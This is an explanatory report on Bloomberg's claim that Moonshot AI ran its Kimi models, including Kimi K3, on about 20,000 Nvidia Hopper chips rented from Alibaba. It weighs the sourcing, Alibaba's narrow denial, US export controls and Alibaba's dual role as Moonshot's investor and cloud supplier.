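# Bloomberg's report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba

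## Who are Moonshot and Alibaba, and what is Kimi K3?

On 31 July 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has an agreement with the Chinese technology group Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described these chips as a key part of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models, according to Rooprai's Reuters summary from the same day. Kimi K3 was then the newest of these models. Alibaba denied supplying one type of chip, the H200.

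### The two companies

Moonshot develops large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, and sells access to them through a chatbot, coding tools and an interface for other companies' software. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, after doing research at Google and Meta and teaching at Tsinghua University. The company's Chinese name comes from Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, Yang's favourite album, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). Its backers include Alibaba, the internet companies Tencent and Meituan, and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China.

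Moonshot has about 300 employees. The research firm Sacra puts its valuation at $2.5 billion in February 2024, $20 billion in May 2026, $35 billion in July and about $50 billion in October. The company plans to list on the Hong Kong stock market in early 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that around the time of the May funding round, Moonshot's financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at just over $200 million, so the May valuation was roughly 100 times that revenue.

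The Kimi name dates from a chatbot that Moonshot released in October 2023. The line of models that leads to K3 starts with Kimi K2, released in July 2025. K2 has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. K2 is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot published the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download.

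Outside tests are a better guide to how good these models were than Moonshot's own. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a version called K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. But it was only a modest improvement on an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it was behind American models, even older ones, at software engineering and hacking tasks. Moonshot then added vision. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training K2.5 on text and images together from an early stage. By April 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the next version, K2.6, fourth on its general index and first among open-weight models, according to its *Kimi K2.6* (2026). By then, the American coding company Cursor had based its Composer 2 agent on K2.5. Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, later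 used K2.5 to generate some early training data for a model of its own.

Alibaba is one of China's established internet giants, with a large online retail business. Its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power, so customers can use thousands of chips without owning a data centre. Alibaba also develops the Qwen family of models, which competes directly with Kimi. Three days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba introduced a preview of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model and claimed that it trailed only Anthropic's best, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

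Alibaba competes with Moonshot but is also one of its largest shareholders, and its cloud business carries Moonshot's products. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud supported K3 as soon as the weights came out, as did Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and opened it to paying users the same day. The weights and a technical report followed around 27 July. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which made K3 the largest open-weight model so far. The previous Chinese leaders, from Meituan and DeepSeek, had 1.6 trillion each. Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, give the more exact figure of 2.78 trillion.

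K3 uses only some of those parameters for each token. Like K2, it is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the model is divided into separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In K3, it picks 16 of 896. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts them at 104 billion, a little under 4% of the total.

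A model's total parameters determine how much memory it fills, while its active parameters roughly determine how much arithmetic each token takes, in both training and use. K3 has more than three times K2's 32 billion active parameters, so each token takes more than three times as much arithmetic. Before Moonshot published K3's active parameter count, DeepLearning.AI's article estimated it at 50 billion, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. That fraction leaves out the parts of the model that every token passes through, which roughly double the count. Any estimate of K3's training compute that started from 50 billion would therefore be too low by about half.

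K3 accepts images as well as text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at one time, is about one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Moonshot says changes to the design and training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into capability.

K3 is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download it, inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own machines. The leading American models don't allow this. But Moonshot's licence requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to K3 to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Few people can run K3 at home, because Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 linked processors.

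### How K3 ranked at launch

Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance and ahead of the other models it tested. It also conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two higher-ranked models. Some press coverage made stronger claims than Moonshot had. Gordon, for example, reported Moonshot as saying that K3 "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the launch post that phrase describes a single test, in which models had to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips.

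Independent testers mostly agreed with Moonshot's own ranking of the models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its index, third behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The next-highest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 51. Vals AI ranked K3 higher, at second overall, and Arena.ai ranked it first at building web interfaces, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

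There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks may overstate how reliably a model does real work. The comparison with Fable 5 is also imperfect, because requests that Fable 5 declines under Anthropic's usage policy can pass automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, notes that such fallbacks occurred on 35% of the tasks. Some of K3's lead on that test may therefore come from Anthropic's filters rather than a difference in skill.

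The gap to the American models looks much wider in hacking, which the British and American governments tested together shortly before K3's weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on about 20. These results are preliminary, come from a small set of tests and concern one kind of skill, but they suggest that K3's third place on a general index overstates how close it was to the American models across different skills.

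Even so, K3 came sooner than many people in the industry had expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had thought a Chinese model this close to the American leaders was about six months further off, Gordon writes. It was also cheaper to use than its American rivals, at $15 per million tokens of output against $50 for Fable 5, although expensive by Chinese standards: GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% the next day. A sell-off in chip stocks was already under way, so K3 cannot take all the blame, but Gordon reports that investors read the launch as evidence against the idea that American companies could keep their lead simply by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. That made the question of what Moonshot had trained K3 on, and where it got the hardware, considerably more interesting. (K3 is no longer Moonshot's newest model. An update,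 Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026.)

### Chips, clusters and what they do

AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time, and language models work in much the same way. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier.

A model like K3 is far too large for one GPU, so companies connect many GPUs into a cluster, with a network fast enough for them to work on a single job together. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on a cluster of machines with eight GPUs each. At eight per machine, 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 machines.

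A cluster can be used to train a model or to serve it. Training produces the model. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users. A training run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, while serving continues for as long as there are customers and needs more chips as their number grows.

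The same GPUs can be used to train a model and to answer users' questions, and a company can move them from one task to the other. So the computing power Rooprai describes as "behind" the Kimi models could mean that the 20,000 chips were used to train K3, to answer users' questions, or both.

The type of chip matters as well as the number, because each generation of Nvidia's AI chips is considerably faster than the last. The Hopper generation dates from 2022 and includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 as less capable versions for Chinese customers, to comply with the US rules at the time. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300 and GB300.

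Bloomberg's sources said the 20,000 chips were from Nvidia's Hopper generation. They said separately that Moonshot can get access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Alibaba's denial concerns only the H200, which is one of several Hopper models.

Moonshot's own publications show that it uses Hopper chips. It trained K2 on H800s. For K3, it ran one of the published benchmarks on H20s instead of the H100s that the official version calls for, and the kernel test included work on the H200. But a benchmark needs only a few chips, and the use of an H200 in a test is weak evidence of who supplied it or what K3 was trained on.

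Access to these chips is a political matter because the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 to slow Chinese AI development. A Chinese model close to the best American models could mean that the restrictions are failing or that someone is getting around them. Washington has since announced a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips as well, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

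## What did Bloomberg report, and how well is it confirmed?

Bloomberg published "Moonshot's Kimi Built on 20,000 Nvidia Chip Cluster From Alibaba" on 31 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot announced K3. The Next Web, a technology news site, dates the story a day earlier, perhaps because of time zones. Other outlets were still covering it in August, so summaries of it carry various dates.

According to Rooprai, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as its source for the agreement. It also reported that the roughly 20,000 chips are Hoppers and provide "a key portion" of the computing power behind Kimi. Several of its sources said the chips were H200s, which is the only one of these claims that Alibaba is known to have denied. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

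### The agreement and the number of chips

The agreement itself is the best supported of these claims, mainly because of how Alibaba responded. If Alibaba were not renting chips to Moonshot, its spokesperson could simply have told Reuters so, but the spokesperson denied only one detail. The Next Web adds that Alibaba declined to say which chips were involved, if not H200s.

Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* reports that Alibaba also confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot. If so, unnamed sources are no longer the only evidence of a deal. But neither Rooprai nor The Next Web mentions a confirmation. The newsletter also loosely treats a White House allegation about Blackwell chips as a competing description of the Alibaba cluster, while the other two outlets describe two separate supplies. I would therefore not put much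 weight on its version of Alibaba's answer.

The figure of 20,000 is less well confirmed. It comes only from Bloomberg's sources and is obviously rounded, and it is unclear whether it refers to chips that Moonshot was using in July or to the maximum that the agreement allows.

The amount of press coverage doesn't make either claim more certain, because the outlets that repeated the story relied on Bloomberg. The stock market's reaction doesn't either, because investors had no more information about the chips than Bloomberg's other readers. They evidently found the story believable. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 7% in early trading on Monday 3 August to HK$125.3, their highest since 3 June, according to Sina's *据报获月之暗面算力大单！阿里巴巴大涨超7%* (2026), whose headline describes the agreement as a big order for Alibaba.

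### Were the chips H200s?

Asia Tech Review quotes Bloomberg as attributing the H200 claim to "multiple people close to Moonshot", which puts the sources on the customer's side of the deal. Engineers who run jobs on a cluster know which chips it contains because they have to adapt their software to them. But people "close to" a company can also be investors or advisers, who may have heard about the hardware second-hand.

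Alibaba knows which chips it rents out, but it has a reason to be careful about what it says, since the type of chip affects whether the arrangement complied with US rules. The H200 is the most powerful Hopper chip, and Asia Tech Review describes it as formerly illegal in China and now available there in limited quantities.

People on both sides of the deal may know the answer, but they contradict each other, and neither published documents nor Moonshot's history settles the matter. Another answer is plausible, though, because Moonshot has already trained a large model, K2, on a different Hopper chip, the H800. A cluster of H800s, H20s or a mixture would fit both Bloomberg's report of Hopper chips and Alibaba's denial.

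The type of chip matters for computing power as well as for the law. The H20 is much slower than the H200 at the arithmetic that makes up most of training, so a cluster of 20,000 H20s would be far less powerful than one of 20,000 H200s.

### What Alibaba denied

Alibaba's emailed statement to Reuters was a single sentence: "The alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless." The denial is emphatic but narrow, because Alibaba did not deny having a computing agreement with Moonshot, dispute the number of chips or say that they were not Hoppers.

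The statement fits the rest of Bloomberg's report most simply if Alibaba provides a different Hopper chip. Alibaba could also, in principle, deny "supplying" chips that Moonshot uses every day, because a cloud company rents out time on chips and does not hand them over. Or the chips might belong to another company, in which case the words "from us" might be important. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas and leased that capacity to customers in China. I find these last two readings less likely, and a short press statement may not have been worded this carefully.

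Alibaba's narrow denial makes the agreement more likely to exist, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmation would be. Companies often refuse to discuss their customers' contracts, so the claims Alibaba didn't deny aren't necessarily true.

Reuters could not reach Moonshot outside business hours, so the lack of a comment in that first story means almost nothing. Moonshot does not seem to have commented publicly on the agreement since. Nvidia, the White House and the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

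Shortly before Bloomberg's report, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, made accusations against Moonshot about Blackwell chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5). These accusations neither support nor contradict the claim about Alibaba's Hopper chips.

### Did Moonshot train K3 on this cluster?

Many readers will have seen the shorter claim that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. The Next Web and Asia Tech Review both attribute that claim to Bloomberg. Radio Seoul (2026) used a similar headline, but its article is a little more careful, saying that the chips helped provide much of the computing capacity for the Kimi series.

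Rooprai's account of the same report makes a weaker claim. It concerns the Kimi models in general, including K3's predecessors and any later versions. It describes the cluster as providing a "key portion" of their computing power, so other chips must provide the rest, and some of that power may go to serving users instead of training.

The published accounts also give no starting date for the agreement, which Bloomberg described in the present tense two weeks after K3 came out. If Moonshot gained access to the cluster only in the spring of 2026, it could already have done much of K3's pretraining elsewhere. If the agreement is older, Moonshot might have trained K2.5 or K2.6 on the cluster too.

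Some of the evidence does suggest that the chips were used for training. Bloomberg also reported that some Alibaba employees were disappointed that Kimi had overtaken the company's Qwen models despite access to similar training resources. That comparison suggests that Bloomberg's sources meant the chips were used for training, and not just to serve Kimi's users. Moonshot also trained K2 on Hoppers, so it is natural to suppose that it trained K3 on the same generation of chips.

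But Alibaba was probably not the only supplier. Semafor reports that Moonshot assembled computing capacity from multiple cloud providers while developing K3. Its report draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*, so this claim comes from a different newsroom than the Alibaba story.

The two accounts are compatible. Pretraining works best on a single cluster, but small experiments, data preparation and testing are easier to spread across several. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 at Alibaba and done much of the remaining work on other clouds, or pretrained it on another cloud and done much of the remaining work at Alibaba. The published accounts don't distinguish between these possibilities.

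They also don't put a number on the "key portion". The Next Web calls it a "substantial portion" of Moonshot's total capacity, which is no more precise. If 20,000 chips were half of the total, Moonshot would have had the equivalent of about 40,000. If they were a quarter, it would have had about 80,000. That difference matters for judging how well the export controls work.

Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Hopper chips through Alibaba for an important part of Kimi's computing power. I think Moonshot probably did at least some of K3's training on them. Saying that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 chips goes further than the evidence, because it implies that the company used the whole cluster, and nothing else, to train the model.

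### What Moonshot has disclosed about its hardware

Moonshot could settle much of this by publishing the details of K3's training. It was more open about its earlier model, K2. InfoQ reported that Moonshot named the chip used for K2 and said each machine had two terabytes of ordinary memory. Moonshot also gave the number of training tokens.

For K3, it left these things out. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), a Chinese guide to how Moonshot pretrained the model, notes that Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it used for the main pretraining run or which model they were. It also did not disclose the total number of tokens or GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. (Tencent, which owns the outlet, is also an investor in Moonshot.)

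The abstract of Moonshot AI's technical report fits that description. It mentions methods for dividing work evenly among the chips and managing their memory, but doesn't name a chip. Nvidia's page about K3 likewise lists the size of the training data as undisclosed.

Moonshot's launch post mentions hardware only in connection with tests. Moonshot used Hopper chips and processors from a second, unnamed vendor, and it tried out a compiler written by K3 on an Nvidia L20. (A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.) A handful of machines would have been enough for all of these tests.

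Nvidia's page lists Blackwell as the supported hardware for K3, but this refers to running the finished model. It is not evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips.

Without official figures, Tencent Technology guessed that Moonshot's resources were similar to DeepSeek's. It thought Moonshot had no shortage of "thousands" of chips equivalent to Hoppers, but probably lacked large installations of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 Blackwell chips. This guess is consistent with a cluster of 20,000 Hoppers, but does not independently confirm Bloomberg's number.

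K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't show that Moonshot had 20,000 chips either. Tencent Technology calculates that the model's weights take up about 5.56 terabytes in a common 16-bit format, so around 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. Training needs much more memory, because the system must also store intermediate results and the information it uses to adjust the parameters, but the article suggests that a few thousand chips could be enough in principle. A larger cluster mostly makes training faster.

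Keeping these details private is not suspicious in itself. The leading American labs usually don't publish them, and Moonshot has to consider both its competitors and the US government. But because Moonshot hasn't published them, outsiders can't check Bloomberg's report against the company's own figures. Without the number of tokens, they also have to estimate how much computation K3 required.

### What remains unreported

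Besides the exact chip and the share used for K3, the main unknown is the cluster's location. The Next Web says it is unclear. Asia Tech Review suggests Thailand, but The Next Web connects Thailand with Moonshot's Blackwell chips, so Asia Tech Review may have mixed up the two arrangements. The location matters because US rules can treat a chip in China differently from one that a Chinese company uses remotely in another country. The 20,000 chips may also not all be in one place, although the word "cluster" suggests that at least large groups of them are.

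The published accounts don't state the price, the length of the agreement, or whether Moonshot has the chips to itself. Alibaba, which owns part of Moonshot, could be charging it the market rate or giving it a discount. An exclusive agreement lasting several years would be much stronger evidence of Moonshot's capacity than permission to use up to 20,000 chips when Alibaba isn't using them.

Later reporting has not filled these gaps. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a November 2026 Bloomberg report on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that deal would involve 256 chips, a little over 1% of the 20,000 in the July report. The same month, The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for access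 to Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Both stories concern a different generation of chips, and neither confirms nor corrects the July report.

Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing may reveal more. Companies that list there normally have to describe their largest suppliers and their significant dealings with major shareholders, and Alibaba could fall into both categories. Prospectuses often identify suppliers by a letter instead of a name and rarely go into detail about chips. But a contract of this size should be hard to leave out altogether, and the prospectus could at least show how much Moonshot has been paying for computing power and when the spending began.

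## Why is Alibaba both an investor in Moonshot and its supplier of computing power?

Alibaba took on both roles in the same deal. In February 2024 it led an investment in Moonshot and paid for part of its stake with computing time on Alibaba Cloud instead of cash. Moonshot got access to chips that were hard to find in China, and Alibaba got a large stake in a promising start-up and a big cloud customer. The arrangement became awkward when Kimi later began to beat Alibaba's own Qwen models.

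### Alibaba's stake

The February 2024 round raised about $1 billion and valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. Its first funding round had valued it at $300 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024). Alibaba provided most of the new money. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, it invested about $0.8 billion for roughly 36% of Moonshot, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report*. The shares are preferred stock, whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or fails.

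These figures don't quite match, because $0.8 billion buys only 32% of a company worth $2.5 billion. Rounding could explain some of the difference. Alibaba may also have bought some shares earlier at a lower price, since the annual report gives the $0.8 billion as a total for the year. The 36% is the safer figure because it comes from Alibaba's own filing.

Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that just under half of the $800 million was cloud credits, which Moonshot could spend only on Alibaba's computing services. Futu republished the report as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. If they were right, Moonshot received a little over $400 million in cash. Alibaba declined to comment.

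Alibaba's share has probably shrunk since then. When a company sells new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller part of it unless they buy enough of the new ones. Alibaba joined several later rounds but didn't disclose how much it invested, according to *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off* (Chen, 2026). Its current stake is therefore unknown, but we can use the size of each round to roughly estimate what it would own if it had bought nothing more. The amounts and valuations in this table come from Sacra, and the last column is calculated from them.

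| Round | Raised | Valuation | Alibaba's share with no further purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 36% (reported) |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | 29% |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 26% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 23% |

The calculation assumes that each valuation includes the money raised in that round. Alibaba's real share would be higher than 23% if it bought more shares in later rounds, and lower if Moonshot issued new shares to employees or held rounds missing from the list. The October 2026 round will have reduced it a little further.

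Sacra dates the $500 million round to January 2025 on one page and December 2025 on another. December seems more likely, because that page also names IDG Capital as the lead investor and lists Alibaba and Tencent as participants. The $45.2 billion in the headline of ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is the July 2026 valuation of $35 billion converted into Singapore dollars.

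### How an investment in cloud credits works

An investor usually pays cash for shares, and the start-up chooses how to spend it. A cloud company can instead pay partly in cloud credits, or pay cash on condition that the start-up spends it on the company's cloud. Either way, the cloud company receives shares for the full amount and also records revenue as the start-up uses its machines to train models.

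Here is an example with invented numbers. A cloud company buys 30% of a start-up for $100 million, half in cash and half in credits. The start-up uses all $50 million of its credits and spends $20 million of its cash on the same cloud. The cloud company therefore reports $70 million of revenue. Suppose each dollar of cloud service costs it 60 cents to provide, mostly for electricity and wear on the machines.

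| Illustrative example | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash paid to the start-up | −50 |
| Cash the start-up spends on the investor's cloud | +20 |
| Cost of providing $70 million of service | −42 |
| Net cost of the shares | −72 |

The investor has paid $72 million for shares priced at $100 million. But this discount exists only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer would have rented them for the same $70 million, the investor has given up $28 million of profit, which brings the cost of the shares to the full $100 million. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so the second case is probably more realistic.

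The example also shows why people call such revenue circular. All $70 million came from the investor, either as credits or as cash it had just handed over. The service was real, but the revenue doesn't show that anyone outside the deal wanted to buy it.

Alibaba's version seems to have been more circular than most. One person told the Financial Times that the money never reached the start-ups. Alibaba instead put it in an escrow account, which holds money until agreed conditions are met, and could count it as incoming revenue, as Futu reports. This account probably overstates how quickly Alibaba could record the revenue. Under the accounting policy in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), Alibaba records revenue when it delivers a service, so credits that Moonshot hadn't used yet should not have counted.

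The credits could have made Alibaba's cloud growth look stronger in the fiscal year after the Moonshot deal, when cloud revenue grew by 11.7 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion. If Moonshot had used nearly $400 million of credits that year, they would have made up almost a quarter of the growth, before counting any similar deals with other start-ups. The following year, cloud revenue grew by another 40 billion yuan, far more than the 2024 credits could explain.

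The credits from 2024 are also unlikely to cover most of the cost of the 20,000-chip cluster that Bloomberg described in July 2026. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 chips continuously costs about $350 million a year, so the credits would have lasted little more than a year. Moonshot probably now pays mostly in money, unless it received more credits in a later round. Its annual recurring revenue was only $300 million in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff, citing Bloomberg, so much of that money would have to come from investors. When the money comes from outside investors, Alibaba's revenue from Moonshot is no longer circular. Some of Tencent's investment in Moonshot may have gone to Alibaba Cloud, which competes with Tencent's own cloud business.

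### Alibaba's other AI investments

Besides Moonshot, Alibaba backed Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI in 2023 and 2024. A manager at one of the companies joked to the Financial Times that anyone who wanted to invest in Chinese AI could just buy Alibaba shares. Alibaba led a funding round for MiniMax weeks after the Moonshot deal and had invested in Zhipu and Baichuan alongside Tencent, according to Fortune (2024).

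Alibaba expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, according to The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg report. Credits have this effect on their own, because they can't be spent anywhere else. It is less clear whether Alibaba's contracts also require it. The arrangement isn't exclusive in practice, since Moonshot reportedly used several cloud providers while developing K3.

The timing of these investments had a lot to do with Alibaba's cloud business, whose growth had slowed to single digits. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled plans to list the division on the stock market, blaming US chip restrictions. It also owned a large stock of Nvidia chips that would lose value once newer ones came out. These included many H800s from the Hopper generation and A800s from the one before. Alibaba kept them in data centres in China and South-East Asia, Futu reports. This makes it more plausible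 that the 20,000 chips are H800s rather than H200s. But the information is from 2024, and Alibaba may have bought or leased other chips since.

Alibaba was also changing how it invested. It had bought control of companies in other industries, sometimes with poor results. Its purchase of the supermarket chain Sun Art, for example, led to losses of more than 25 billion yuan. Alibaba has since preferred smaller stakes in companies that supply or use AI. The best-known success is the memory-chip maker CXMT. Chen estimates that an investment of 7.6 billion yuan in CXMT had grown to more than 140 billion by July 2026. The AI start-ups have had mixed results. Zhipu's shares have risen sharply, while Baichuan and 01.AI have moved away from developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products are built.

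### Kimi and Qwen

Alibaba's investment in Moonshot has done well, but that success has to some extent hurt Alibaba's own Qwen models. The Next Web notes that K3 outperforms Qwen on key benchmarks, which explains the disappointment Bloomberg reported inside Alibaba.

But saying that both had similar training resources may be unfair to the Qwen team, because two groups with similar numbers of chips can use them very differently. Moonshot is small and concentrates on a single line of models. Alibaba released three updates to its Qwen models in the three months before its 2026 annual report, while also developing separate models for video and interactive worlds. The comparison is fairer if Bloomberg's sources meant only the chips available for the largest training runs, but it's unclear from the published summaries what "similar" covers.

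K3's lead over Qwen may also have been brief. Three days later, Alibaba introduced a Qwen preview that was, by its own assessment, roughly level with K3 or ahead of it.

Qwen is also far more widely used by some measures. Its open-weight models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, more than Meta's or Google's, according to Fortune (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly. Still, many developers need a small model they can run cheaply, and K3 is much too large for that.

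Alibaba rents chips to Moonshot while also competing with it, most directly for chatbot users and for businesses that pay by the token. In November 2025 Alibaba launched a Qwen app that competes with Moonshot's Kimi, and it has spent heavily to attract users. Its sales and marketing costs rose from 14% to 24% of revenue in the 2026 fiscal year, and Alibaba named the app as one of the main causes.

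### Why would Alibaba supply a competitor?

The simplest reason is that renting out computing power is one of Alibaba's main businesses. Alibaba reported cloud revenue of 158 billion yuan ($22.9 billion) for the 2026 fiscal year, up 34% from the year before. AI products made up 30% of the cloud division's sales to outside customers in the final quarter. A cloud company that turned away customers with competing products would lose a lot of business, and other AI developers would wonder whether it might refuse them too. Joseph Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in 2024 that the cloud division already hosted half of China's generative AI companies.

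But the rent from Moonshot is small next to the possible gain on the shares. Alibaba's cloud division makes an operating profit of about 9% on its revenue. If that margin applied to $350 million of rent, Alibaba would earn roughly $30 million a year. Between May and July 2026, the estimated value of its stake (see above) rose from about $5.2 billion to $8.2 billion. That $3 billion increase is more than the cloud division's total operating profit for the previous fiscal year. The gain is only on paper, though, and Alibaba may not be able to sell its shares until some time after Moonshot lists in Hong Kong.

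Alibaba would own those shares whoever supplied the chips, though, so the gain is a reason to supply Moonshot only if Moonshot would have done worse without Alibaba's cluster. If Moonshot could have rented similar chips elsewhere, Alibaba would have lost the rent by refusing, without helping Qwen. If Moonshot couldn't, Alibaba would have held back a competitor by refusing, but also reduced the value of its investment. It is unclear from the published evidence which is true, but 20,000 Hopper chips would have been difficult to replace in China.

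The stake also partly hedges against Qwen losing customers to Kimi. Alibaba owns all of Qwen and perhaps a quarter of Moonshot. If a customer leaves Qwen for Kimi, Alibaba loses all of the profit from that customer and gets back about a quarter through its shares, plus some of the rent Moonshot pays for computing power. If the customer would otherwise have gone to DeepSeek or ByteDance, Alibaba gains. Alibaba Cloud also offers K3 to its own customers, so it can earn something from hosting the model even when they prefer it to Qwen.

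The main cost to Alibaba is the chips themselves. American companies can replace Nvidia chips that they rent out by ordering more, but US rules limit what Alibaba can buy. Each chip that Moonshot uses for a long training run is one that the Qwen team can't use at the same time. Money alone doesn't solve this, although Alibaba is spending a great deal of it: its capital expenditure rose from 32 billion yuan in the 2024 fiscal year to 126 billion ($18.3 billion) in 2026. After free cash flow turned negative, it sold new shares in August 2026 to pay for more AI investment. Caixin's *Alibaba’s $12 Billion Share Sale to Fund AI Push Sends Stock Lower* (2026) reports that the stock fell 8.5%. (The share count and price in the same article come to about $10 billion, not $12 billion.)

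Alibaba could ease the shortage with AI processors from its chip subsidiary, T-Head, which now produces them in large numbers. Alibaba says they can handle both training and inference. If they can answer many of Qwen's users, more Nvidia chips become available for training or for customers such as Moonshot. But Alibaba's claim is a sentence in an annual report, which is little evidence of how well the chips perform in very large training runs.

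On these figures, the deal looks sensible for Alibaba as a whole, even if it is bad for the Qwen team. The cloud division gets a large customer and the parent company's stake has grown about tenfold, but the Qwen team has to compete with a stronger Kimi. That would explain why some employees were disappointed with the deal although Alibaba's shareholders seemed to like it. The deal would look less sensible if chips were so scarce that supplying Moonshot had delayed a major Qwen model, but there is no public evidence of this.

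### What does Moonshot gain and risk?

For Moonshot, the main attraction was getting enough chips in one place. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times in 2024, adding that Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and that access to one that size was very hard to get. A start-up with cash but no chips could not have trained a model like K2, let alone K3. Renting also spared Moonshot from buying hardware that would soon be out of date.

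Moonshot depends on a competitor for computing power it can't easily replace. Alibaba could raise the price, give Qwen priority when chips are short, or decline to renew the agreement. One person familiar with such deals told the Financial Times that start-ups had less power to negotiate cloud prices because they relied on funding from China's internet companies. A cloud provider can also usually see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, even without looking at the customer's data, so Alibaba could probably tell when Moonshot had started a large training run and roughly how big it was.

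Alibaba's stake gives Moonshot some protection, because anything that seriously damaged Moonshot would also cost Alibaba billions of dollars. But the two companies could still have smaller conflicts, such as over which of them gets the next batch of chips. As a large holder of preferred shares, Alibaba may also have a say in some of Moonshot's major decisions, though the terms are not public.

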